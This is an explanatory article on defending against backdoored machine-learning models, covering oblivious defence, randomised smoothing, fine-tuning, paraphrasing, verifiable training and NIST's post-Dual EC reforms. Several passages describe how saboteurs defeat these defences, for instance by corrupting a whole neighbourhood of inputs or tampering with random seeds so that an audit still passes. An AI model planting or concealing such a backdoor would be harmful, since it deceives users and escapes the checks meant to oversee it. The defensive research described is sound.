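A scan that finds nothing still leaves a user unsure whether to trust a model. *Mitigation* means processing a model or its answers so that a backdoor does no harm, whether or not anyone has found it. Or Zamir, one of the cryptographers who proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable, compares mitigation to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no damage if there are none. Cryptographers already had such remedies for machines they couldn't trust.

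### Reverse firewalls

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015), in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, ask how people can communicate safely when someone may have sabotaged their computers. They propose a second machine, the reverse firewall, which sits between the computer and the outside world and can alter messages in both directions. The firewall has to meet three requirements.

1. If the computer works correctly, the protocol still works with the firewall in place.
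2. The user gets the security that the protocol promises, however the computer behaves.
3. The computer can't leak anything to the outside world through the firewall.

Another guessing game defines the third requirement. The adversary designs a sabotaged computer, and a referee secretly puts either that computer or an honest one behind the firewall. The adversary sees the messages that come out and has to say which computer sent them. If no feasible strategy does noticeably better than guessing, the messages don't even reveal that the sabotage took place.

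Users don't have to trust the firewall either. It holds no secrets and handles only messages that anyone on the network could see, and the protocol has to be secure without it. A company can therefore chain firewalls from several suppliers and be protected if any one of them, or the computer itself, works properly.

The firewall's main tool is *re-randomising*, which means replacing a message with a random equivalent. ElGamal encryption shows how this works, using the same small numbers as the toy version of Dual EC. All results are remainders after division by 101. The receiver's private key is 7, and the public key is 27, the remainder of 2⁷. To send the message 5, a computer picks a random number r and transmits the pair

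(2ʳ, 5 × 27ʳ).

For r = 39, the pair is (18, 38). A sabotaged computer could leak a bit by trying values of r until the first number was even for a 0 or odd for a 1. The firewall prevents this by picking its own random number t, then multiplying the first number by 2ᵗ and the second by 27ᵗ. For t = 48, these factors are 25 and 78, and the pair becomes (46, 35). The receiver raises 46 to the seventh power, which leaves 7, and divides 35 by 7 to recover the 5.

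The firewall needs only the public key and never learns the message. The first number in the new pair is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, whatever r the computer chose, so whether it is odd or even carries no information. The second number depends only on the first and on the message.

The firewall can't control the message itself. The computer could encrypt the user's business plans instead of the 5, and the intended receiver could read them. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz note that no firewall can prevent this kind of leak in protocols meant to let one party send the other a message of its choice. A computer could also leak information through the timing of its messages, so a practical firewall would have to control when they leave.

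Triggers need a different precaution, which is to re-randomise incoming messages before they reach the sabotaged computer. In an *oblivious transfer* protocol, for example, Bob receives one of two messages from Alice, and she doesn't find out which one he chose. Her sabotaged computer could wait for one particular opening message from Bob and then send him a combination of Alice's two messages. Re-randomising Bob's messages prevents him from delivering that trigger. More recently, *Guarding the Signal* (2025) applied reverse firewalls to secure messaging.

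### Immunising a random number generator

A user may have to use a suspect random number generator because it is built into hardware or because a standard requires it. Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, studied whether a user could make such a generator safe by processing its output, which they call immunising it. Juniper relied on a similar idea when it assured customers that an older generator would scramble Dual EC's output.

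According to *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* (Ball, Dodis and Goldin), work from 2015 showed that hashing each of a generator's outputs before anyone sees it fails in general to disable a backdoor, even with a perfect hash function. Any other fixed way of processing the output fails too, because a saboteur who knows the method in advance can design the generator around it. The 2015 remedy is to mix a random public value into the hash, but somebody has to choose this value after the saboteur has committed to a design, and everyone has to trust the choice. The proof also treats the hash function as ideal or makes an unusually strong assumption about it. Ball and colleagues show that no proof of the usual kind could rely on an ordinary hardness assumption instead. *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016) found that generators could contain stronger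 backdoors than the 2015 work had envisaged.

Another approach is to run two copies of the generator from independent secret starting states and combine their outputs. The simplest way is XOR, which outputs a 1 wherever the two bit streams differ. Ball and colleagues prove that this is insecure, assuming that certain noisy equations are hard to solve. The saboteur can build a generator whose outputs are secretly encryptions of zero, using a scheme that lets the key holder still recognise the XOR of two such encryptions. Hashing the two outputs together works if the hash function is ideal, though again a proof from ordinary assumptions seems out of reach.

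Combining copies of one generator doesn't remove a backdoor, because every copy shares it. If the generators come from different makers, XORing their outputs gives unpredictable bits as long as one generator is secure and the others have no access to its output. This works because unpredictable bits stay unpredictable when XORed with any independent stream. Cryptographers call this kind of method a *combiner*. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point out that a combiner requires at least one secure component and must itself be implemented securely.

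### A calculator that is wrong on a few sums

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues on undetectable backdoors included a way to "immunize" a model while it is in use. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a theory, building on 1980s research on programs that correct their own mistakes.

Their example is a calculator that gives wrong answers to 15% of sums, scattered at random. It adds and subtracts on a circular scale, like a clock, so adding a random number to any starting number gives a completely random result. Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, uses the sum 595 + 1431. A cautious user never enters this sum. They pick a random number, say 208, and ask for

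595 + 208 = 803, 1431 − 208 = 1223, and 803 + 1223 = 2026.

They then repeat this with other random numbers and accept the most common result.

Each round needs three correct answers, so it succeeds about 61% of the time (0.85³), compared with 85% for a single direct question. But each round uses different questions, so the same error usually doesn't recur in the next. After 101 rounds, the right total has an outright majority about 99% of the time, and more rounds make an error even less likely. Tampering with 595 + 1431 alone would therefore not change the result.

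A task is *randomly self-reducible* if the user can replace any question with random-looking questions of the same kind and work out the answer to the original from the replies.

The example relies on the errors being scattered at random. A saboteur could instead make the model fail on every sum that begins with 595, which would ruin every round even though such sums are a tiny share of the total. To withstand deliberate sabotage, each replacement question must, on its own, look like an ordinary random input. A model that is right about nearly all ordinary inputs will then probably be right about each replacement, wherever the saboteur put the errors.

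### What counts as a safe answer

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues count a model as backdoored if a saboteur picked it with malicious intent from the many that may be accurate enough for the task. This broad definition covers a tax office's fraud detector that secretly favours certain people, even if it has no trigger.

The notes to Vafa's lecture, by Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026), define safety with a *simulator*, an imaginary procedure that can use trustworthy data but has no access to the suspect model. A defence is secure if its answer to every input has almost the same probability distribution as the simulator's, no matter which accurate model the defence started from. The saboteur can't influence the simulator's answers, and so can't noticeably influence the defence's answers either. The defence must also be accurate overall and require far fewer resources than training a new model,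 since otherwise the user could discard the suspect model and train a new one.

Under this definition, a safe answer can still be wrong. A bank might refuse a customer a loan by mistake, but the saboteur could not have targeted that customer.

The defence doesn't require reading the weights or assuming that the maker is honest. The user does have to check that the suspect model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of trustworthy examples. The remaining assumption is that the correct answers follow, at least approximately, a rule of a suitable kind. In Christiano and colleagues' work on runtime detection, the attacker chooses the data and a referee picks the trigger at random. Here the saboteur may choose the input but doesn't control the data.

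### Where the defence works, and at what cost

Suppose the correct credit score is three times an applicant's income plus twice their savings. An applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 1 should score 14. The defence draws a random line through the point (4, 1), picks two other points on it, such as (9, 3) and (14, 5), and runs the model on those instead. If the model returns 33 and 52, the score rises by 19 per step, so the score one step back from 33 is 14. The defence repeats this with other lines and takes the median, so an occasional corrupted answer does not change the result.

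The hard part is choosing points that lie on a line with the applicant but individually look like random applicants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this for inputs spread evenly over any bounded region without dents or holes. But when each input consists of many numbers, random points tend to lie far from any given applicant, so the defence has to extrapolate over a long distance, which magnifies small errors.

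For polynomials, which can also contain squares, cubes and products of the inputs, the defence queries the model at more points on the line and fits a curve through the outputs. A third result covers certain yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees. The defence queries the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses its own trustworthy data to measure how much each one matters. This produces a complete new model, whereas the other two methods clean one output at a time.

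The table ignores constant factors. Here *n* is the number of inputs and *d* is the degree of the polynomial, which is 2 if it contains squares and 3 if it contains cubes.

| True rule | Learning it from scratch | What the defence uses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | At least *n* examples | No examples, and a number of questions that doesn't depend on *n* | Errors grow up to *n*-fold |
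| Polynomial of degree *d* | Roughly *n*ᵈ examples | No examples, and questions in proportion to *d* | Errors grow by up to (*nd*²)ᵈ |
| Decision tree of depth log *n* | About *n*^(log *n*) steps by a standard method | Trustworthy examples, and a number of steps that is a fixed power of *n* | The suspect model may be wrong on only about 1 in *n*² inputs |

The basic defence for linear functions guarantees answers only to within 20*n* times the model's error, where *n* is the number of input fields. If a loan application has twenty numerical fields, the model must be right to within $1 on most applications for the defence to guarantee each answer to within $400, and the saboteur can still steer the answer inside that margin. If the noise in the real data is assumed to be harmless, an improved version makes errors grow somewhat more slowly and stops the saboteur from pushing answers systematically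 up or down. For a cubic polynomial, the same twenty fields multiply errors by 180³, or nearly six million. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that rapid growth of this kind is unavoidable if the defence must recover the true value at every point.

The decision-tree result gives the largest reduction in computation. With 1,024 yes-or-no inputs, the standard learning method would need about 1,024¹⁰, or 10³⁰, steps, which is infeasible. The defence needs far fewer, but it only works if the suspect model is wrong on at most about one input in a million, and checking that alone would take millions of trustworthy examples.

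Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models. So far, the proofs mostly cover rules so simple that a user would seldom need an outsider's model. People buy large neural networks for tasks whose rules nobody can write down, and it is hard to know whether the assumption about the world holds for those tasks.

### Voting among noisy copies

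In *randomised smoothing*, the user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most frequent answer. If a backdoor affects only isolated inputs, most of the noisy copies won't trigger it. The method doesn't require the task to follow a known type of rule.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this gives a guarantee for any model. Let σ be the strength of the noise and *p* the share of noisy copies that produce the winning answer. The smoothed model then gives the same answer to every input within a distance

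R = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. R is the *certified radius*. Suppose an image's brightness values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5. If 99% of the noisy copies agree, R is about 1.16. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, this allows a change of 0.003 to each, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. If only 60% agree, R falls to 0.13. Stronger noise can enlarge the radius, but it also obscures the picture, so fewer copies agree and accuracy suffers.

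A trigger that changes the input by more than the certified radius may still work. A saboteur can also defeat the method by corrupting the model's answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. To get a particular fraudulent tax return approved, they make the model approve that return and all similar ones. The model then gives the wrong answer for nearly all the noisy copies, so *p* is close to 1 and the certified radius is large. The certificate guarantees only that changes within that radius won't alter the answer, which can still be wrong. The model's overall accuracy hardly changes, because the neighbourhood contains a tiny share of all possible returns.

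Oblivious defence resists this attack because it spreads its questions over the whole range of ordinary inputs. A saboteur would have to corrupt a large part of that range to affect the result, and ordinary accuracy tests would reveal the damage. Smoothing works on many more kinds of task but offers much weaker protection against a saboteur with a specific target.

### Is mitigation easier than detection?

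Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare two ways of handling a malicious input. A detecting defender must raise an alarm whenever the model's answer is wrong, while a mitigating defender may instead supply a correct answer. Neither may raise many false alarms on ordinary inputs.

For classification, detection is provably possible exactly when mitigation is. A defender who can detect bad inputs can return the model's answers to all other inputs, which counts as mitigation. Conversely, a defender who can produce correct answers can compare them with the model's and raise an alarm when they differ. This works because each input has only one correct label.

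The second argument fails for generative models. Two good translations of a sentence may share few words, so a difference between them doesn't show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming several advanced cryptographic tools exist. Each question in the task has a level of difficulty, and every valid answer is itself a harder question. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until one is too hard for the model. Encryption hides the difficulty, so no detector can tell this question from an ordinary one. A mitigating defender collects enough fresh data to answer either, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. If the model was trained on a million examples, about a thousand more are enough, up to constant factors.

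The task is contrived, and the theorems assume that whoever trained the model was honest. Gluch and Goldwasser say that the equivalence for classification may not hold when the trainer has planted a backdoor. For someone who downloads a model, the main lesson is that comparing answers is a poor way to catch sabotage when many answers are acceptable.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

Two common remedies change the model itself. Fine-tuning trains it further on clean data in the hope of overwriting the backdoor. Pruning removes units inside the network whose activity looks abnormal.

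In their May 2026 study of image classifiers, Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate inconsistently across configurations, and they call it unreliable as a defence on its own. They conclude that researchers should invest in remedies that don't depend on detection, and cite the theory of oblivious defence as an example. But fine-tuning doesn't depend on detection either, so a remedy needs more than that to be reliable.

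Signature backdoors usually survive further training because the training examples never trigger them, and the same may be true here. Training then doesn't push the weights behind the backdoor in any particular direction, so they may or may not change enough to break it.

A user also can't easily tell whether fine-tuning has disabled a backdoor. Researchers can measure how often the backdoor works before and after fine-tuning because they planted it and know its trigger. Someone who downloads a model would see only that it still performs well on ordinary inputs, as it did before.

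Pruning requires a kind of detection, because the user has to decide which units are abnormal. Pruning may work against a careless saboteur. Choudhary and colleagues argue that existing defences rely on structural traces, and they designed their backdoor to hide those traces. Pruning might also harm normal performance in a network with Eggen and colleagues' backdoor, which strengthens a direction the network needs anyway.

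### What is missing for open-ended text

A reverse firewall works because many ciphertexts decrypt to the same message and a simple public procedure turns one into another. A defender can correct the calculator because the laws of arithmetic relate the answers to different sums. In both cases the defender knows the relationship in advance, without relying on the suspect machine.

A request to a language model rarely offers anything comparable. If a user wants a program that checks passwords, for example, nobody knows how to replace that request with random, ordinary-looking ones whose answers would combine into the program. It is also hard to establish that the suspect model is accurate to begin with, because many different programs would be acceptable. Vafa and colleagues list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible "in any meaningful way". Another open question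 is whether smoothing and oblivious defence could work together.

Paraphrasing is the closest counterpart to re-randomising. If a trusted program rewords each request before the suspect model sees it, a trigger that depends on an exact phrase will probably disappear. But a faithful paraphrase will preserve a trigger that depends on meaning, such as the software engineer's biography in Lyons Keenan and colleagues' tests. A saboteur can also corrupt all paraphrases of a request together, as with smoothing, because they belong to the same neighbourhood.

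Paraphrasing the model's answers could destroy a message hidden in the choice of words, much as a reverse firewall does. But a good paraphrase preserves bad advice, and a rewritten program that behaves exactly like the original will have the same security hole. For most users of a language model, the main danger is the content of the answer, which a reverse firewall doesn't change.

*Distillation* means training a new model to imitate the suspect model's answers. If none of the training questions contains the trigger, the new model's training data won't include the planted behaviour. The new model might still learn something else if the saboteur had hidden information in the ordinary answers. To satisfy the simulator definition, it would have to be practically the same whichever accurate model it had imitated. That is a much stronger requirement than showing that one known trigger has stopped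 working. Distillation also takes a lot of computing.

Voting among models from different makers resembles a combiner, but a vote needs an honest majority, whereas XOR needs only one honest random number generator. The models also have to be independent, so no two can descend from the same original. Their text outputs have to be comparable before anyone can count votes. Users could get round this by asking each model a narrower question, such as whether a given program is safe to run, but the result would then depend on how well the honest models can detect a subtle flaw.

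The theorems on oblivious defence cover none of these three methods. If one of the methods disarmed a known backdoor in an experiment, that would be useful evidence about that backdoor, but it would not establish protection against every possible pattern of errors, which the calculator has.

For some requests, users can check the answer without trusting the model. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer can verify every step, so it doesn't matter whether the model has a backdoor, as long as the user stated the theorem correctly. Most requests can't be checked this way. For example, a program can pass every test its user thinks of and still contain a saboteur's flaw.

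## Can a user verify how the weights were made?

A supplier might claim that it released a particular file, that nobody has altered the file since, and that a stated training process produced the weights inside it. Existing tools can verify the first two claims. The third is much harder to prove, and some of the backdoors in the white-box theorems would stay hidden even if the supplier provided a complete and truthful record of the data and code.

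### Signatures and lists of ingredients

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, and nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. If a developer publishes the hash of a model, downloaders can check that their weights are identical to the ones the developer hashed. If the developer also signs the hash, downloaders can check whose key signed it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a specification for signing models this way. The signing software hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so the signature check will fail if an attacker swaps the weights on a download site.

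These checks don't protect users from a malicious or compromised signer. The attacker behind the 2024 xz backdoor was one of the project's maintainers and signed the release archives that carried it into Linux distributions. Juniper's official updates included a constant that an intruder had inserted.

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. The SPDX and CycloneDX formats, which companies already use for software, now have fields for a model's datasets, base model and training settings. Such a list can help a company find out which of its products derive from a suspect model. But the supplier fills in the list, and a saboteur would leave out the sabotage.

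### Rebuilding from source

Software engineers have a stronger check, the *reproducible build*. The developer publishes the source code and fixes every detail of the compilation, so that anyone who compiles it gets the same program, bit for bit. If several independent groups rebuild the program and their hashes match the published one, users know the program came from that source. Part of the malicious code in xz was in the signed release archive but not in the public source repository, a discrepancy that this kind of comparison can expose.

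The equivalent for a model would be to repeat the training. Even an auditor who had the developer's data and could afford to do this could get different weights, because computers round the result of every calculation, so the order of additions matters. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding loses the 1, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different types of graphics processor add numbers in different orders. The discrepancies grow over many updates, and the auditor can't tell whether the hardware or a saboteur caused them.

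Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, overcame this problem for small models. The trainer calculates at higher precision than necessary and rounds after each step, so that two machines nearly always get the same number. In borderline cases the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. On three types of Nvidia processor, the method exactly reproduced the training of a language model with 117 million parameters. Mistral Large 4 has more than 8,000 times as many parameters.

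### Logging the run and repeating a sample

An auditor can avoid most of the computation by repeating only parts of the training. The developer regularly saves a *checkpoint*, which contains the current weights and whatever else the training program needs to continue. It publishes a hash of each checkpoint during training, so it can't substitute different checkpoints later. The auditor picks some segments of the run, repeats each from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

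The developer must not know in advance which segments the auditor will choose. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore selects them with a random value that doesn't exist until the developer has published the hashes, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. It is essential that the auditor repeat the training in these segments. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a hashed training ledger without this step, and acknowledges that the ledger shows only that the record is intact, not that the training was done correctly.

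A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, including the optimiser's running averages, can take up more than ten terabytes. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) replace most checkpoints with fingerprints, which they compute by multiplying the weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the result. Their system records a fingerprint before and after every update and replays about 1% of updates in full. In a test on a model with 2.02 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The test covered 100 million tokens of text, a small fraction of what a model of that size is normally trained on.

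The system detected nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace training data on the scale that published poisoning attacks need, partly because such attacks affect many updates. If 500 updates are false and the auditor replays each with a probability of 1%, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But a saboteur who edits the weights directly may need only one false update, which the auditor would miss 99% of the time by replay alone. The auditor can replay more updates, but this takes proportionately more computation.

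The trainer controls the computer on which the log is made, so the fast version of Liu and Sharma's system puts the signing software in an obfuscated program and assumes that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour. Their security proof instead assumes a cryptographically secure method of attestation, which would be slower.

### Attested hardware

Some processors contain an *enclave*, an isolated area that runs a program out of reach of the computer's owner and signs a statement identifying that program. Training a large model entirely inside enclaves is impractical because they have too little memory and the training is spread over many machines. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use enclaves only to spot-check a cloud company that fine-tunes a model for a client.

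The company trains the model on ordinary processors. It divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps, and sends the client hashes of the numbers that pass from one block to the next. The client later chooses some blocks, and an enclave repeats them and compares the results. The client never sees the weights, so the company can keep them secret. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the method slows training by 11% to 36%. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

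The enclave accepts small differences from rounding, so a saboteur could make equally small changes in every block without being detected. Users also have to trust the maker of the processor. Jin and colleagues assume that the client already trusts the base model, so their method could show that fine-tuning added no backdoor, but not that the base model had none.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

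A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show, without revealing the data or the weights, that it carried out a calculation correctly. Users don't have to trust a processor maker or repeat any of the training, but they do need to know what calculation the proof is about. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes these proofs as showing that a developer trained a model with some public algorithm, so a developer using them can't keep the training method secret.

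The obstacle is how long the proofs take to compute. In *zkLoRA* (2025), Liao, Wang and colleagues proved fine-tuning steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Proving one step on a single example took between 122 and 249 seconds, and the required cryptographic commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Anyone could then check the proof in under four seconds. When Xia and colleagues measured a later version of the system on a model with seven billion parameters, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself, depending on the length of the text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster method, also for adapters, that takes about 17 to 31 seconds per step.

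Even at the lower ratio of 5,000, proving every step of Mistral Large 4's two-month training run on the same hardware would take more than 800 years.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving how well the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some test inputs, and the developer proves how well the committed model does on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds, regardless of how long the training had lasted. This is useful against a developer who exaggerates a secret model's abilities. But it only tests the model on inputs the auditor thought of, so a backdoored model would pass with a valid proof.

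Proof software can also have flaws. Xia and colleagues found that a public version of one prover for language models still accepted a proof after they changed the weights, because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim.

| Approach | Largest model reported | Cost | What the user still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million parameters | A second training run | The starting weights |
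| Logged updates with 1% replayed (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The starting weights and the obfuscated signing program |
| Spot-checks in an enclave (Jin and colleagues) | 14 billion, fine-tuning only | 11% to 36% more time | The base model and the processor maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion, adapters only | 5,000 to 11,100 times an ordinary step, measured at 7 billion | The base model and the adapter's starting weights |

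### Honest data, honest code and tampered random numbers

The last column matters because the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues require only tampered random numbers, not false data or code. Publishing those numbers afterwards doesn't help, because the theorems imply that feasible tests can hardly distinguish them from untampered ones.

An auditor who repeated such a run exactly, from the same starting weights, would therefore reproduce the backdoor. Liu and Sharma give the verifier the complete starting state, but their protocol doesn't establish how the trainer chose it. Liao and colleagues' proof takes the adapter's randomly initialised weights as an input. In *OVIG* (2026), the model's owner publishes hashes of the starting model, the data and the training rules before training begins. This prevents later changes, but the owner could have tampered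 with the starting model before hashing it. In each case the saboteur could pass the audit with an accurate log.

These theorems don't cover ordinary language models, but random numbers are among the easiest parts of training to verify, so auditors have little reason to leave them out.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The user can supply the random numbers, the developer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together by *coin-flipping*, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Suppose three organisations need a random number from 0 to 99. Each picks a number, combines it with a long random string so that nobody can guess the number from its hash, and publishes the hash. Once all the hashes are public, the organisations reveal their numbers, say 37, 82 and 65. The total is 184, and they keep the last two digits, 84. If even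 one organisation chose at random, every result was equally likely, and the hashes stop anyone from changing their number after seeing the others. An organisation that dislikes the result could still refuse to reveal its number, so the rules must cover that case.

For a real model, the organisations would generate a *seed* of perhaps 256 bits, which a standard pseudorandom generator would expand into billions of starting weights. An auditor could repeat the expansion and compare the result with the first entry in the training log. The seed would also have to determine every other random choice in training, such as the order of the examples.

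Goldwasser and colleagues warn that checks of this kind suit a customer who knows which training procedure it wants and only rents computing power. They leave open the harder case, in which the supplier also provides the expertise and so chooses the procedure. Someone who downloads a finished model had no say in how it was trained.

### Nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers

Cryptographers who design an algorithm alone often take its constants from a source that leaves them little choice. These constants are called *nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers*, after the magician who shows the audience an empty sleeve. The hash function SHA-256 starts from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers, and the cipher Blowfish uses the digits of π. A designer's word that a constant is random is not enough. The designers of the Russian hash function Streebog reportedly said that its substitution table was random,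 but in 2016 Alex Biryukov, Léo Perrin and Aleksei Udovenko showed that the table had a hidden structure.

A natural-looking origin can still leave a designer considerable freedom. Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and six colleagues demonstrated this in *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), usually known as the BADA55 study. They played a saboteur who must derive an elliptic curve from a familiar mathematical constant by a respectable-looking procedure. By varying its details, they obtained curves whose published constants contained the characters BADA55 ("badass"), which stood in for a secret weakness.

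Six particular hexadecimal characters appear at a given position in about one in 16⁶, or 16.8 million, random constants. A designer who wanted them there could generate nearly that many candidates through choices that all seem plausible. Starting from any of 17 well-known numbers, such as π, e, √2 or cos(1), and using any of seven standard hash functions would give 119 combinations. Another 17 decisions between two equally reasonable options, such as whether to round a number up or down, would bring the total to 119 × 2¹⁷, or about 15.6 million. The public would see only the combination the designer chose and a sensible reason for each part of it.

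How much this matters for models depends on how rare the desired weakness is. The hidden patterns in the white-box theorems are so rare that a saboteur couldn't expect to find one by trying even billions of seeds. A short seed and a public generator would therefore protect well against those backdoors, even if the developer had some choice of seed. They would protect less well against a flaw that occurs in one in a million sets of starting weights. Nobody has shown that useful flaws of this kind exist. If they appeared only after training, a saboteur would have to pay for a training run to test each seed.

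A developer can give up any choice over the seed by first committing to its data and code, then taking the seed from a public random value generated afterwards. *SciCheck* chooses segments to audit in the same way. Developers sometimes abandon a run and start again, so restarts would need a rule too. A developer who could restart secretly could keep drawing seeds until a convenient one came up.

### What a developer could show today

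A developer about to train a two-billion-parameter model might want to prove that it trained the model honestly. It could publish the data and code, take the random seed from a public value not yet known, log every update, and let outsiders replay a sample of the updates. It could then sign the final weights, whose fingerprint should match the last entry in the log. These techniques all exist, and their measured overhead is modest.

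The model could still contain a backdoor, because it will learn from poisoned data even if the training is honest. But the saboteur would have had to put the poison in data that everyone could inspect. Kaneko's theorem on poisoning also suggests that the trigger rule would be easier to recover than in the cryptographic constructions, at least for a defender with enough examples of triggers.

A developer with secret training data could let an auditor replay parts of the training run in confidence, though the public would then have to trust the auditor. A developer that only fine-tunes an existing model could offer spot-checks run in a secure enclave or, for a small adapter and a short run, a zero-knowledge proof. Neither of these would show that the original model is free of sabotage.

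None of the systems described here has been shown to work on a model with a trillion parameters, but the developer of such a model could at least publish hashes of its checkpoints during training and keep enough of the checkpoints for later spot-checks. It has to start before the first update, because after the run it could publish hashes for an invented history. A developer that has finished training without this record can sign the weights and explain how it made them, but users will have to trust the explanation.

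## What have standards bodies and governments done?

A government can demand records that ordinary users can't get, and it can refuse to buy from suppliers who withhold them. After Dual EC, NIST changed how it develops cryptographic standards. For AI models, American officials have paid most attention to the supplier's nationality, while the European Union has set duties for suppliers from any country. No government yet requires proof that a model's weights contain no backdoor, because nobody knows how to provide it.

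### How NIST changed after Dual EC

In September 2013, NIST warned against using Dual EC and reopened the standard for public comment. In November it announced a review of how it developed all its cryptographic standards. In December a panel President Obama had appointed after the Snowden leaks urged the government to support encryption standards and stop undermining them.

NIST then asked outside experts to examine what had gone wrong. They included Ronald Rivest, who co-invented RSA encryption, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. NIST's advisory committee published their reports in July 2014 and told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it would depend less on the NSA's. NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but it had to be able to judge and reject that advice. The committee also wanted NIST to seek changes to its legal duty to consult the NSA wherever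 that duty stopped it from developing the best standards independently.

Congress kept NIST's duty to consult the NSA, so the new procedures NIST published in March 2016 (NIST IR 7977) set out how to work with the agency more openly. They commit NIST to principles such as transparency, openness and technical merit, and to letting the public comment on drafts.

More openness might well have stopped Dual EC. In 2004 one of its named authors learned by email that Q was in essence a public key, and that the NSA did not want this discussed in public. If outside cryptographers had seen the email, some of them would surely have asked who held the private key. But NIST's commitment to openness can be trusted only as far as NIST has kept it. In 2022 Daniel Bernstein sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA over quantum-resistant encryption, saying NIST had not answered his requests.

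NIST had already used a better way of choosing algorithms, open competition, when it adopted Dual EC. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a new standard cipher. They submitted 15 candidates and attacked one another's designs in public for two years before NIST chose a Belgian design, now known as AES. NIST later held competitions for a hash function and for quantum-resistant encryption. Competitors have a strong incentive to find flaws in one another's designs. In 2022, for example, two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived several rounds of the quantum-resistant competition, in about an hour on an ordinary processor.

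A competition can expose weaknesses that experts can find by studying a design, but it can't show whether the designer kept a secret. NIST's 2016 call for quantum-resistant algorithms therefore required every submitter to explain where their design's constants came from, to help rule out backdoors. NIST can also change a winning design. In 2013 it proposed lowering some security levels of Keccak, the winning hash function, to make it faster. There was no sign of sabotage, but the plan caused an outcry so soon after the Snowden leaks, and NIST dropped it.

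French and German security agencies also recommend combining a new quantum-resistant algorithm with an older one, so that an attacker has to break both. The same kind of combiner protects users from a suspect random number generator. The NSA does not require a combiner for US national security systems because it is confident in the new algorithms alone.

| Measure | Effect on sabotage | Limit |
|---|---|---|
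| Open competition | Helps detect weaknesses that experts can find in the design | Cannot reveal a secret that the designer kept |
| Explaining every constant | Makes a backdoor harder to plant | A designer may have many plausible explanations to choose from |
| Publishing drafts and comments | Makes a backdoor harder to plant, and may give outsiders evidence of intent | Covers only what officials record and release |
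| Combining two algorithms | Makes a backdoor in one of them less useful | Costs more computation, and engineers must implement the combination correctly |
| Withdrawing a suspect standard | Makes an existing backdoor less useful | Products already in use may keep it for years |

### Distrust of Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published two families of ciphers, Simon and Speck, for small devices such as sensors and electronic tags. It then asked ISO to adopt them as international standards. Delegates from several US allies, including Germany, Japan and Israel, were suspicious. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters in 2017, "I don't trust the designers." The NSA withdrew the weaker versions, but critics complained that it had been slow to explain the ciphers' design and the size of their security margin. In April 2018 the ISO committee ended the project to standardize them.

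These ciphers leave little room for a backdoor like the one in Dual EC. Speck scrambles data by repeating three simple operations: addition, bit rotation and XOR. It has no large unexplained constants that could conceal a private key. The delegates feared that the NSA knew an attack that academic cryptographers had not discovered. Another country's experts might discover such a weakness too, so the NSA would take a risk by planting it in a cipher that Americans would also use.

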